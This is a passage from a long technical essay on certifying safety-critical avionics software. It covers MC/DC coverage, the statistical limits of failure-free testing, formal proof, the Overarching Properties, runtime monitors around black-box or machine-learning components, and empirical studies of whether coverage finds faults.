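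Hayhurst and colleagues explain that only the untraceable parts of the object code need extra work, contrary to the common belief that the developer must repeat the MC/DC analysis on all the object code. A developer may measure MC/DC on object code, but must show that the result is equivalent to measuring it on the source.

Many compilers produce code that stops evaluating a decision as soon as the result is certain, with a separate branch instruction for each condition. Taking every such branch both ways does not guarantee MC/DC, though engineers long assumed it did. For example, three tests take every branch both ways in the decision (A and B) or C: one with A and C false, one with A and B true, and one with A true, B false and C true. These tests don't show the effect of B, because a program that left B out would give the same three results.

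These analyses were difficult to automate for a long time. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska built two tools for an Airbus control system, one to trace object code to source code and one to analyze coupling (*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, 2015). Certification authorities accepted the method for level A.

### Resolving a gap

Tests can run every line of code and still fall short of MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an aircraft with two generators. If one fails, the software should shed part of the electrical load, and if both fail, it should shed the full load. The testers try three cases: both generators failed, only the first failed, and only the second failed. These tests satisfy MC/DC if the programmer writes the partial-load rule as "exactly one generator has failed", using a single built-in operator. If the programmer instead writes the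 same rule as "at least one has failed, and not both", the tests fall short because MC/DC then also requires a case in which both generators work.

The fault lies with the tests. A tester should have checked that the software sheds no load when nothing is wrong, and could have written that test from the requirement alone. The omission became visible only because the code was written in a particular way.

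When tests turn out to be weak, Chilenski advises developers to add the missing tests and also correct the method that produced the weak ones. Testers who missed one error condition because they gave little thought to errors have probably missed others that leave no gap in coverage.

He found that the most common underlying problem was an undocumented design or coding decision. Most of these decisions should have produced derived requirements. DO-178C adds that the developer must give the safety assessors each derived requirement and the reason for it.

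Developers normally remove extraneous code, and must then repeat the checks and tests affected by the change. NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on coverage for the agency's own projects, is more lenient. It says that leaving such code untested may be acceptable, though the project manager may want to make sure it cannot run by accident. It also tells the project's safety staff to assess the risk.

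*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that DO-178C moved the work of justifying deactivated code into planning and design, so the developer must identify the code early and design the mechanism that keeps it switched off. If another approved configuration uses the code, the developer tests it in that configuration. If no configuration will ever run it, DO-178C allows the developer to build it to a lower software level or verify it less thoroughly.

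Some necessary code is hard to reach with any practical test, such as code that repeatedly checks whether a piece of hardware is ready. Hayhurst and colleagues accept less than 100% coverage from testing in such cases if the developer documents exactly which code did not run and supplies a supporting analysis.

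## How far passed tests can go on their own

Passed tests alone cannot show that the most critical aircraft software is safe enough. If they could, coverage analysis would be unnecessary. Statisticians can calculate how many failure-free tests it would take, which depends mainly on how rare failures have to be, and for this software the number is far more than anyone could run.

### The length of a failure-free test

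A program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs gives the same result, so its failures may not seem random. But nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive, and this uncertainty lets engineers describe failures with probabilities. Suppose a program fails p times per hour on average, at a constant rate. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse makes the test long enough that such a program would survive it with a probability of at most α:

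e^(−pt) = α, so t = −ln(α) / p.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so ruling out a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours requires running the program for about 3,000 hours without a failure. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, p is the probability of failure per demand and t is the number of demands.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
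|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives the same figures of 30,000 demands and 3 billion hours. The formula does not depend on how engineers built the system, so it appeals to anyone who wants a statistical certificate for an AI model treated as a black box.

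Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but usually not enough to confirm aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. The fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's calculation would fly about 10 million hours in its lifetime, a three-hundredth of the hours needed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

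### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals. Reliability growth models use the pattern of past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be, without testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six bugs. A program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet their target. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would be enough, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

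The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so fixing each one makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the old one.

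Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no shared failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

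Butler and Finelli did find one exception, for systems that seldom have to act and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives N inputs per mission, each test takes R seconds, and the allowed probability of failure per mission is P, the average wait for the first failure is

N × R / P seconds.

With ten inputs per mission, a tenth of a second per test and P = 10⁻⁹, testing takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. For a system that receives one input a month, it takes only 16 days. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so they get no such reduction. The tester must also check every answer, which can take much longer than running the program.

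Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They argue that the main doubts then become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the answers is correct. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers have attributed to their 1993 paper, because what testers can establish varies from system to system.

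### What a clean record supports

A 95% confidence level means that a program with the unacceptable failure rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not give the probability that a program that has passed will keep working. To find that probability, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior) and then updates these probabilities after seeing the test results.

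Suppose the assessor knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the updated density gives

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion such hours.

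Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because assessors usually know something about the software. So they ask how confident an assessor must be before a 1,000-hour test to conclude, once the program passes, that it has an even chance of running another million hours without failure. Nearly all of that confidence comes from whatever persuaded the assessor before the test. In one of their examples, the assessor must already put the chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points. In another, the starting figure is 49.9%.

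### Assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Random tests very rarely reach the leftover branch in the braking rule, but its failure rate on the road depends on how often that one distance occurs there. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change in flight conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

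The simplest formulas also assume that the probability of failure stays constant and that one result does not affect the next. Daniels and Tudor think these assumptions are usually false, because most programs store information between runs. They describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter exceeds 65,535, so it passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on the next leap day. For the same reason, running a million copies for one hour each does not show that any copy would run for two hours without failing.

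In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how much doubts about the independence of tests matter. In their model, a test result may make the same result more likely in later tests. In the extreme case, the first result repeats forever. A program that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

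They then considered an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that the results cluster in this way. As failure-free tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. After a very long clean record, it starts to seem more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the judge was missing failures. This is a worst case, not a best estimate, but it means more passes of the same kind cannot remove the doubt, so the assessor has to investigate the tests.

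The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor say that a software change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. Restarting after a repair can be too generous, because it discards the evidence of the failure. A more cautious approach keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give figures for an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed and initially regards every probability of failure as equally likely. The assessor needs 4,602 demands in total if none fails, and 9,229 if one does.

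Finally, someone must be able to tell a correct output from a wrong one. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. They were late because the requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor list this accident and the 737 MAX crashes as cases where software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Any number of tests judged against those requirements could have passed without revealing the danger.

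### Routes that DO-178C leaves open

DO-178C has a section on alternative methods, which developers may propose to the certification authority. According to the FAA's guide to the document, the section covers exhaustive input testing, product service history and software reliability models, among other subjects.

Exhaustive input testing means running every possible input. DO-178C allows it to replace another verification activity when a component is simple and isolated enough for engineers to bound its inputs and outputs. The developer must define the complete set of valid inputs and outputs, show by analysis that the inputs are isolated, and justify the test cases. A component with two 8-bit inputs has 65,536 combinations, which take about a minute to test at 1,000 tests a second. But if the component remembers earlier inputs, the tester must also try every sequence that could affect the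 result. A component that responds to the last ten values of a single 8-bit input has about 10²⁴ such sequences.

This method comes closest to assurance from inputs and outputs alone, because it tests every case. But it works only if the list of inputs is complete. A clock, a hidden counter or a value that another program leaves in memory can also affect the output, and test results cannot rule these out. Engineers have to do that by examining the design, which is why DO-178C requires the isolation analysis.

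Aviation applies a similar idea to circuits. DO-254, *Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*, classifies an item as simple only if a comprehensive set of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. For a small logic circuit, engineers can do this by testing every combination of inputs and any internal states. The developer must still verify the item and control its configuration, but does not need to document the design process extensively. Every other item counts as complex and needs fuller evidence about its design. An assembly made only of simple items may itself be complex.

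Product service history is the record of how software has performed in actual use. Under DO-178B, a developer could receive some certification credit by showing that this history demonstrated equivalent safety. The authority would consider whether the software was stable and under configuration control, how well users reported problems, how similar the old environment was to the new one, what errors had occurred, and what changes the developer had made. Under DO-178C, the main considerations are whether the history is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and how the developer collected and analyzed problem reports. The developer must describe the history in the plan it submits to the authority.

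A long record may still lack the details an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned action. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. If the record shows that the monitor failed but not in which way, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It may also be hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

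DO-178C offers no guidance on using reliability models based on measures of the development process, because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". It also states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so safety assessors cannot use the level the way they use hardware failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini objected to the same position in the drafts of DO-178B. As they saw it, the aviation industry demanded an extremely low probability of failure, recognized that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepted software on other, insufficient evidence. In 2011 they complained that some people were using their argument about the limits of testing to defend this practice. They preferred to design systems that depend less heavily on software, or to admit the uncertainty and decide openly whether the risk was acceptable. They cited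 draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Salako and Zhao report that the target at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based primary protection system and one in 10,000 for its hardwired backup.

Daniels and Tudor think the service record has largely answered the objection. They write that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. The record is impressive, but most of it accumulated after regulators had approved the software. It also reflects the whole process, including reviews and coverage analysis, so it cannot show that the tests alone would have been enough.

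### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The same statistics give much stronger results when an assessor has good reason to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, let the assessor give this a probability, P. If the software is fault-free in this sense, it will never cause a safety failure in the use for which the assessor examined it. If not, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next n will also succeed is

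[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)²ⁿ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor can use the worst-case value of q instead of estimating it. That value is intermediate, because the tests would almost certainly have revealed a large q, and a tiny q would hardly affect the next n demands. This is called conservative Bayesian inference because it gives the most pessimistic answer consistent with what the assessor is prepared to claim. The table applies the formula to a future run as long as the past one.

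| Belief before testing that the software is fault-free | Lowest probability that a second run of equal length will succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

The method guarantees nothing without some prior belief that the system is fault-free, so the confidence justified in two systems can differ greatly even if their test records are identical. The even odds in Littlewood and Strigini's example depended on treating all failure rates as equally plausible, an assumption that this method avoids. The prior matters more as the future period gets longer, and over an unlimited period the guaranteed probability of operating without failure falls back to P, the prior probability that the system is fault-free.

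Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to aviation. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe, that alone could satisfy the regulation's wording, which says that such failures must not be expected in the lifetime of an aircraft type. But there is a 10% chance that the program does have such a fault, and it might then fail on one flight in 100, which nobody would accept. About 300 representative flights without a failure would rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, and that is a feasible amount of testing.

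This also suggests an answer to Rushby's conundrum about why more evidence of correctness should lead to a lower failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their retrospective that good development practice is evidence that a program may be free of faults, not that it has any particular failure rate above zero. On this view, the extra work at level A raises P.

The value of P is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a company could point to similar products that it built with the same process and that appeared fault-free, or to its use of a verification method, such as formal proof, that is known to catch a high percentage of faults. However, nobody can be certain that the earlier products were fault-free, or that the new one is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also shows that a short record is weak evidence. If a process has succeeded n times out of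 n, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, it still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini added that nobody was systematically recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

Vague prior evidence can make the required test much longer. In the example of 46 future demands, Salako and Muhammad replaced the full prior with a partial one, in which the assessor states only how likely the probability of failure is to fall in each of three ranges. The number of failure-free demands needed rose from 4,602 to 46,861. With some other choices of range, after a single failure no number of later successes can support the claim.

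Stronger prior evidence may also reduce the problem of dependent tests. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, when the assessor gives some probability to the software being fault-free, the cautious estimate stays much closer to the ordinary one, even after a very large number of passes. But Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the prior strongly influences the answer for targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who claims to meet such a target needs to justify the prior with something other than the tests.

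## What may stand in for structural coverage

A coverage figure such as 100% MC/DC describes a set of tests. Regulators want it because it helps reveal weak tests, incomplete requirements and code that no requirement calls for. A developer who verifies a program without running tests has no coverage to measure, but still has to look for those problems. Regulators therefore accept some other evidence in place of coverage.

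### Proof instead of tests

In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to prove that a program meets a requirement for every possible input. DO-178B mentioned this only briefly, as a possible alternative method. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that lets developers replace some tests with proof. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes the supplement while it was still being drafted. A method qualifies only if it is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false.

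There are three main kinds of formal analysis. Theorem proving builds a mathematical argument that a property holds. Model checking explores every possible behaviour of a model and produces a counterexample if the property fails. Abstract interpretation calculates with simplified descriptions of the data, such as the range in which a number must lie.

The braking rule shows what proof can add. The requirement is that the brake is on exactly when the distance is at most 50,000,000. With the leftover lines in place, the brake is on exactly when

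distance ≤ 50,000,000 and distance ≠ 12,345,678.

The two conditions differ at one value, so the proof fails, and a model checker would give 12,345,678 as the counterexample. It would do so even if the programmer had hidden the exception in a lookup table, where coverage analysis could miss it.

Airbus has used proof in place of some tests of small routines on the A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains the method. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, which states what the routine may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. Dassault experimented with proof on flight control software for its Falcon business jets, to check that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assumptions in the program. The analysis took about a person-month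 to set up and then saved about a person-month on each release.

Proof replaces only part of the testing. Engineers usually prove properties of the source code, so they must also show that the compiler preserved those properties in the object code. Airbus still tests how its routines work together, and Brown and colleagues expected testing of the object code to remain mandatory.

### What the developer must show in place of coverage

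DO-333 replaces structural coverage analysis with four demonstrations. The table includes Airbus's way of making each one.

| What the developer must show | Problem it guards against | What Airbus does |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification of each requirement | The proof depends on a false assumption | Proves each contract for all inputs and verifies every assumption |
| A complete set of requirements | No requirement covers some input or output | Uses a tool to check that the contracts cover all inputs, and reviewers to check that they specify every output |
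| No unintended data-flow relationships | An output depends on data that should not affect it | Compares the data that the code uses with the design |
| No extraneous code | The program contains code that serves no requirement | Proves all code that can run against the requirements, and has an independent reviewer look for code that cannot |

A proof applies only where the engineer's assumptions hold. Suppose the engineer specifies that the distance sensor reports only whole metres. The proof of the braking rule then succeeds because the assumption excludes 12.345678 metres, but the brake will still come off if the sensor ever reports that distance.

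The data-flow check catches a fault that the proof misses. Suppose the leftover code doesn't affect the brake but erases the vehicle's fault log at 12.345678 metres. The proof still succeeds, because the brake is correct at every distance. But the check shows that the log now depends on the distance, which no requirement calls for.

To show that the requirements are complete, the developer must show only that they specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. If nobody thought of giving the vehicle a horn, the program has no horn output to check, so the requirements can still look complete. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. Under the 2010 proposal that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

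DO-333 also requires engineers to look for extraneous code by review or analysis "other than formal". According to Moy and Ledinot, any practical formal tool would miss some of this code, and DO-178C does not allow a tool that can miss what it is supposed to find.

In a 2011 presentation, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, Joyce says that formal methods had to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach, including in avoiding unintended functions. All four demonstrations depend on access to the design or the code, so a developer who uses proof replaces one kind of evidence from inside the system with another.

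### The three Overarching Properties

In December 2015, the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on a more general basis for approval, which would cover software, hardware and whole systems. Further meetings produced three Overarching Properties. The idea is that an authority can approve any product that has all three. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines them:

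- Intent: The defined intended behaviour must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior."
- Correctness: Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation must be correct "with respect to its defined intended behavior."
- Innocuity: Any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require must have "no unacceptable impact."

The desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software submitted for approval. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions, inside and outside the system. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

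If the requirements give a braking distance of 50 metres but the vehicle needs 80, intent fails. If the requirements correctly give 80 but the programmer types 40, correctness fails. The leftover branch violates both correctness and innocuity, because the brake should have been on and no requirement called for the branch. If the extra code only erased the fault log, it might violate innocuity alone.

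Innocuity addresses the same concern as the search for unintended functions, but it allows extra features that do no harm. Holloway explains that it allows them because developers often reuse a component when they need only part of it. Innocuity also gives further assurance that derived requirements have not introduced a danger.

### Whether innocuity can be shown from outside

The definition of innocuity does not mention code, so it can apply equally to a circuit or a neural network. Holloway imagines a perfect oracle who truthfully answers whether a product has each property. Anyone who could consult this oracle would need to know nothing about how the developer built the product. Real authorities have no oracle, and Holloway concludes they will still need insight into the development process, though perhaps a different type of insight.

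One way to show innocuity is to find every part of the implementation that no requirement calls for and show that it is harmless. This means examining the implementation itself, because ordinary tests of its inputs and outputs can miss such a part, as they did with the braking rule. For a small, isolated component, testing every possible input may be enough.

Another way is to show that the component cannot cause unacceptable harm whatever its parts do. Holloway's explanation allows this. The safety assessment must cover the whole implementation, but engineers can identify limits on any portion they cannot analyze directly, as with some off-the-shelf products.

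Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, needed a substitute for structural coverage because engineers can't always match parts of a neural network to requirements. They list the ways the network could fail, then require each one to be addressed by the requirements for either the network or the equipment that receives its output. They conclude that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable impact. This follows only if the list is complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

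### A sealed component with a monitor

Suppose a supplier sells a sealed unit that drives the vehicle and will not reveal how it works. The vehicle maker adds a monitor, a short program that reads the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. When the vehicle has only just enough room to stop, the monitor cuts the motor and applies the brake, whatever the unit commands. If the brake takes half a second to act and then slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, the distance needed to stop from v metres per second is

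0.5v + v²/10 metres.

This is 50 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 75 metres at 25 metres per second, so a monitor that always acted only at 50 metres would be too late at the higher speed. The monitor has to allow for any speed the unit might set.

Engineers can verify a program this small very thoroughly. The sealed unit may still contain the leftover branch, but if the unit commands the brake to release at 12.345678 metres, the monitor keeps the brake on, whether or not anyone knows the branch exists. For this one danger, the argument does not depend on how the supplier built the unit or on the unit's test record.

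Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a slide deck from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes its appeal for machine learning. The learned component "may still contain surprises", but the surrounding system prevents them from affecting safety. Slagel (2024) presents a mathematical framework for proving that such a system is safe even though one component remains an untrusted black box. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, give an example already in service on military aircraft, in which the untrusted component is the pilot. The system warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

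A monitor protects only against the dangers it checks for. The sealed unit could still stop the vehicle on a railway crossing, and the monitor itself could cause a collision by braking hard in front of a lorry. The monitor also needs a safe backup to switch to. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the backup works from any state in which the monitor might switch to it.

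The monitor also does not show that the unit does its job, because a unit that never moved would fail on correctness without ever triggering the brake.

The argument also requires the unit to have no other way of causing harm, such as overwriting the monitor's memory. Engineers have to examine the connections between the two to rule this out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a sensor and a guard that rely on similar input data, which could make both fail together. If the unit and the monitor share a distance sensor that reports 500 metres when a wall is 10 metres away, neither will brake. The vehicle maker can therefore do without the unit's code, but still needs internal evidence about the monitor, the backup and how they are connected.

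Experts disagree about how far a runtime monitor reduces the need to examine the component it monitors. The standards organization ASTM, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual design-time assurance. Brat and Pai argue that the developer must still assure the monitored component, as a further defence against unforeseen hazardous interactions. They point out that ASTM also tells designers not to substitute monitoring for good design. ASTM's position is easier to defend for a vehicle that can stop than for an aircraft whose backup must fly and land it.

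### When an argument is good enough

The Overarching Properties lack the agreed stopping point that coverage gives developers and regulators. In 2017 and 2018, the working group tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties, but case studies revealed deficiencies in the criteria. The group then turned to written arguments, in which applicants explain why their evidence is sufficient. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and judging these arguments. Holloway conceded in 2019 that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience.

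According to *Overarching Properties*, a page from the engineering consultancy Patmos, participants at the first public presentation in 2016 were concerned about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save money.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), reply that checklists work when an industry already agrees on the objectives. For a new technology, applicants also have to propose and justify the objectives. This is a good reason to require an argument, but a regulator still needs a way to decide when to accept one.

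Critics also call the properties too abstract to be practical. Daw and Holloway answer with 14 case studies, five of them on AI. In one, engineers examined a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. They could show innocuity but not fully show intent or correctness, because it was unclear whether the data were representative. The case suggests that the properties can reveal gaps in the evidence. It tests innocuity less stringently, because the worst consequence of a failure was minor.

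A more basic objection is that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient. Holloway accepts this, but says that supporters had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not be approved, and that nobody had done so by 2019. This is weak evidence, because the definitions are so broad that almost any serious flaw counts as a failure of one of them. Holloway notes that nobody has proved existing approaches sufficient either. However, existing approaches have a long service record, which the new one lacks.

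Developers can already use proof under DO-333, but the Overarching Properties had no comparable standing by mid-2026. In July, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were considering the properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards cannot assure, such as machine learning. The FAA sponsored their report, but it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Holloway describes the properties as an additional route to approval, so companies that prefer DO-178C could keep using it.

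## Does structural coverage find faults?

The committee behind DO-178C published little evidence for its coverage requirements. In the official rationale, Holloway found only that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory for level C and "considered" decision coverage sufficient for level B. For MC/DC, the committee pointed to experience on three aircraft programmes, where engineers had borrowed a method from hardware testing to show that each term in a logical expression can affect the result. Some people in the industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and found few errors, but companies seldom published their testing data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from academic experiments.

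### The HETE-2 satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried to supply some data in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*. HETE-2 was a small satellite MIT built for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept it pointing the right way, and a failure could have meant losing the satellite. The software had ten modes, and much of its logic decided when to switch between them.

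The researchers first tested each mode from its specification, using a simulator. These tests found several errors, including a threshold set 1,000 times too high and a mode switch that omitted a required delay. They then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to fill the gaps in coverage.

Most of the unexecuted code was for handling errors. The simulated magnetometers had never failed, so the software had never switched to the backup. The tests also had not included a corrupted sensor message, a clock that jumped backwards or an impossible voltage reading. Some of the unexecuted code was dead, and the developers removed it.

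One coverage gap exposed an error in how the software tracked the satellite's solar paddles. An early version recorded them as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. After the paddles opened, the software would have kept using the stowed satellite's inertia. The effect was too small for the testers to notice in simulation, but the coverage report showed that the condition had never been true.

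Most of the added tests passed, but they exposed two more problems. An invalid magnetometer selection crashed the program. When one sun sensor reported an error, the software discarded the data from every sun sensor, which was reasonable for a brief glitch but not for a permanent failure.

Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker coverage measure would not have been enough, but their evidence is thin. Only one of the problems they describe needed MC/DC to reveal it, and they say that problem would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have caught the paddle error, although they attribute this to the particular operator in the expression.

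They describe the study as one data point. It also had no comparison group, such as a second team that spent the same time writing more tests from the specification. An aviation project might have avoided some of the gaps, because DO-178C requires robustness tests for abnormal conditions, and a failed sensor is an obvious one. Other gaps would have remained because they came from features the specification left out, such as the voltage check.

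### Coverage as a target and as a check

Adding tests to raise coverage also makes the test suite larger, and a larger suite tends to find more faults whatever its coverage. Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, separated the effect of coverage from the effect of size by comparing suites of equal size. They studied four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump.

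They distinguished between using coverage as a check and using it as a target. When coverage is a check, a developer creates tests by some other method, then measures which code those tests cover. When it is a target, the developer has a tool read the code and generate tests to cover it.

For each system, the researchers made 250 mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate error each. To study coverage as a target, they used a model checker to generate tests that satisfied MC/DC. To study it as a check, they generated 1,000 random tests and selected small subsets that kept the same coverage as the full set. They compared both kinds of suite with purely random suites of the same size. The table gives the median percentage of mutants detected when the tester sees only the system's outputs.

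| System | Generated to reach MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, selected using MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
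| Infusion pump manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On all four avionics systems, the tests generated to reach MC/DC did worse than random tests. Using MC/DC as a check helped by at most 5.3 percentage points, though the difference for part 1 of the cockpit display could be due to chance.

The generated tests often triggered a fault without revealing it in the outputs. On part 1 of the cockpit display, they detected 88.6% of mutants when the researchers compared every internal variable with its correct value, but only 18.6% when the researchers compared just the outputs. The model checker tended to produce tests of one or two steps that left most inputs at their default values, so a wrong value inside the program had little chance of reaching an output. Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004), in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria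 = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, had found the same problem with a model of a flight guidance system containing 100 seeded faults. Their generated tests averaged barely more than one step, and random tests that took the same total time found more faults.

Random testing did badly on the docking and infusion pump systems, where much of the behaviour appears only after a particular sequence of inputs. Even 1,000 random tests satisfied fewer than two thirds of the MC/DC requirements there. The generated tests did much better, but still missed most of the mutants.

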